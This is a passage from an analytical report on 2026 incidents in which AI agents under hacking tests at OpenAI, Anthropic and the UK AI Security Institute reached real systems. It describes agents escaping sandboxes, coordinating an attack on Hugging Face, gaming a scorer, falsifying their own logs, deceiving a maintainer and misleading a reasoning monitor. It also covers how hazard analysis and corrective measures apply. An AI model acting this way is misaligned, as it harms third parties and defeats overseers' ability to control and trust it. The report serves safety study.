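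Few people have the necessary experience, so the same people often have ties to several of the organisations involved. Li lists Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers to the Standards Authority, though the organisers may not have approached everyone under consideration. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and his research centre once included METR's predecessor. If the authority accredited METR as an auditor of OpenAI, either adviser would have a conflict of interest to manage. Other industries have this problem too, but they have many more qualified people to choose from.

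Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. So developers have some reason to limit evaluators' access, although doing so can keep evaluators from seeing evidence of risk.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

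A dispute at OpenAI showed how hard it can be to reconcile secrecy with outside scrutiny. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

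OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the three researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

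The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property and said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

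*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a longer Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of revealing details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the records of the attack. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to reporters, and the three denied sharing any with outsiders.

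Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the app but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang said the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier and had reported the sensitive message she opened by mistake. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

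Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can genuinely want to protect its designs and still discourage staff from speaking to evaluators. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to them, and he wants companies to adopt clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

Withholding information about model design from evaluators is also awkward, because the dismissed researchers had warned that new designs could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Apollo has to assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect such reasoning. METR has no access to the architecture of Anthropic's models.

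Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI included METR in the November agreements. Under Apollo's agreement, however, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

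## What the 2026 incidents show about the missing methods

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people or organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were themselves dangerous, even though frontier safety frameworks rely on capability tests to discover dangers. The incidents are a rare chance to see whether the organisations had neglected methods that engineers already use or needed methods that nobody had developed.

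### What happened in the tests

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. They worked in sandboxes, computing environments that OpenAI meant to keep closed off from the internet and from each other. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. In its August technical report, OpenAI describes a series of warnings:

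- **Late May.** Staff noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** After a shared software service failed, responders found that it had an intruder with administrator-level control. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
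- **19 July.** Another alert led to an investigation. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

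Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had soon worked out how to produce passing answers, but they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

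OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and neither company knew. One model took data from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real.

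AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models, made to compare two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

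### Sorting the causes

In the table, a cause is ordinary if a hazard analysis could have found it by treating the agent as an unreliable component, without assuming anything about its goals. A cause is special to agents if it depends on an agent pursuing a goal, cooperating with other agents or reasoning about its situation.

| Contributing cause | Where it occurred | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access left open by mistake | Anthropic | Ordinary |
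| Misunderstanding between the developer and its contractor about internet access | Anthropic | Ordinary |
| A shared service and login that connected supposedly separate agents | OpenAI | Ordinary |
| Heavy reliance on one layer of protection | Anthropic | Ordinary |
| No live monitoring designed for the test | All three | Ordinary |
| Warnings that did not lead anyone to stop the test | OpenAI | Ordinary |
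| A risk judgement made for weaker models and not revised in time | AISI | Ordinary |
| No clear limits in the prompt on what the agent could target or do | Anthropic, AISI | Ordinary |
| Impossible or wrongly described tasks | OpenAI, AISI | Uncertain |
| Unknown flaws in supporting software | OpenAI | Uncertain |
| Safeguards switched off to measure full ability | All three | Uncertain |
| Training that rewarded cheating | OpenAI; suspected at Anthropic | Uncertain |
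| Coordination among agents | OpenAI; to a small extent AISI | Special to agents |
| Efforts to trick the test's scoring | OpenAI | Special to agents |
| Biased reasoning about whether targets were real | Anthropic | Special to agents |
| Deception of real people to complete a task | AISI | Special to agents |

Most of the evidence for the ordinary causes comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, own investigation and planned fixes.

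### What a hazard analysis could have found

A HAZOP team studying Anthropic's tests could have paired "more" with "internet access" and asked what would happen if a closed environment turned out to be open. The team would then have asked who checks that the environment is closed before a run, and who would notice during the run if it wasn't. Anthropic has since named both checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

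At OpenAI, the result would have depended on where the team drew the boundary of the analysis. The team might have found nothing wrong if it had analyzed only one sandbox, but including the shared software service would have shown that the service connected all the sandboxes and was therefore a possible source of common mode failure.

AISI's main mistake was in change management. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit this quickly enough as models became more capable. Replacing the model under test with a much stronger one is a large modification, and IEC 61508 would require an impact analysis first. The affected runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, although that disclosure concerned agents that escaped a closed environment.

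Detection was slow at both companies. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. In a follow-up letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and it found only in August. AISI, by contrast, stopped every run within an hour of its security alert, but the activity had already been going on for three days.

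Hindsight makes all these causes look more obvious than they were. A fairer way to judge the methods would be to give a team the test plans without telling it what went wrong. Mylius's STPA exercise, from a year before the incidents, comes closest to this. Two of his scenarios, the late shutdown and the hidden notes, resemble what happened at OpenAI, where on-call staff let a run continue after an alert and agents left notes in shared storage. He did not predict that other agents would read the notes and reply.

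### Behaviour special to capable agents

Engineers who install 1,200 copies of a component expect some to fail and know that a shared defect could affect every copy, but they don't expect the copies to organise themselves. Wijk and colleagues found agents that assigned work to others, recruited volunteers and settled disputes over shared resources. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board joined the attack, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as out of scope and unethical.

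Agents also interfered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all apparently small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but investigators of such incidents have to check whether the agent altered the evidence, which engineers investigating a burst tank would not normally have to do.

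Anthropic has changed how it classifies the cause of its incidents. In July, it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

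### Causes that are hard to sort

Broken tasks are an ordinary quality problem, but at OpenAI they had unusual consequences. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A valve given an impossible instruction would fail to carry it out, whereas these agents kept looking for another way. Fixing the tasks might not be enough, since some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

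OpenAI's agents also used software flaws that nobody had known about. Analysts could not have listed those flaws in a hazard analysis, but they could have considered what would happen if the shared service failed in any way. Security specialists plan for an intruder who searches for such flaws, and safety engineers usually do not, so this cause lies between two established fields.

All three organisations had deliberately switched off safeguards to find out what the models could do. Process plants also sometimes bypass a trip for maintenance, but they normally put temporary protection in its place. The three organisations relied on the test environment instead. In OpenAI's later experiments, restoring the instructions and software that surround its public models reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

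Training is the hardest cause to classify. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model had rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that the agents probed more often as training went on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that could be passed by cheating. The model then attacked simulated outside systems in pursuit of its tasks. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The dangerous behaviour is new, but flawed exercises are a defect in the production process. Anthropic had been creating exercises faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. These failures support the critics' demand for evidence from the whole development process.

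### Neglected methods or new hazards

A critic can call these basic engineering failures, since any accident investigator would be familiar with an open connection, a shared login and an ignored alarm. Anthropic's July account largely supported this reading, because in it the company blamed its operations rather than its models. Anthropic has since changed its mind about the models, but it still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

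That argument is weaker for OpenAI, whose agents broke out of an environment it had closed. A defender can say that no standard gave OpenAI reason to expect more than a thousand agents to cooperate on an attack. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of its kind and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called it "absolutely wild" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence.

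However, OpenAI staff had already seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. To log a hazard, someone only has to record what happened, ask what it could lead to and take responsibility for the answer, even if no standard contains a precedent. With such an entry, OpenAI might still have underestimated the danger, but it would have had a reason to stop the run on 27 June, and it could have done so without understanding why the agents cooperated.

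The case for new methods is strongest where the agent's own reasoning caused the incident. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A systematic search might have identified that combination, but nobody has an established way to predict how a model will reason in such an exercise. Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for a single root cause of its biased reasoning and did not find one.

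### The corrective measures

Many of the measures that followed, apart from the temporary pauses, would look familiar to a safety engineer.

| Measure | Adopted or planned by | Counterpart in safety assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent barriers between agents and the internet | OpenAI | Independent layers of protection |
| Monitors that stop a run or block an action | All three | A trip |
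| Checks that the environment is sealed before each test | Anthropic, also for outside testers | Inspection before start-up |
| Written limits on targets and permitted actions | Anthropic, also for outside testers | A defined operating context |
| Checks that each task has a permitted solution | Anthropic, also for outside testers; AISI | Review of requirements |
| Regular automated attacks on the company's own defences | OpenAI | Periodic testing of safety equipment |
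| Set levels of severity, and rules on who may stop a test | OpenAI | Alarm limits and named responsibilities |
| A justification each time agents get internet access | AISI | Approval of a hazardous operation |

One of OpenAI's new rules reverses the decision of 27 June. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule applies the burden of proof from traditional safety assurance on a small scale. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

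Other measures deal with the agents themselves. Both companies are changing their model training to discourage cheating, and OpenAI is adding training and tests for how agents respond to messages from other agents. IEC 61508 offers little guidance on either. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. A trip that failed on 30% of demands would not qualify even for SIL 1, so the newer models' own behaviour cannot yet serve as the main protection.

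Unlike a pressure sensor, a monitor can be misled by the reasoning of the model it checks. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor is not an independent protection if the same faulty argument can mislead both it and the model.

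Neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's August post names a recognised method of hazard analysis or states how often an agent may escape before the risk is too high. Each company mostly worked backwards from what had gone wrong. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. However, Wijk and colleagues' agreement did not cover that question. The 20 September incident, which also involved a configuration error, came less than a month after OpenAI published its plan.
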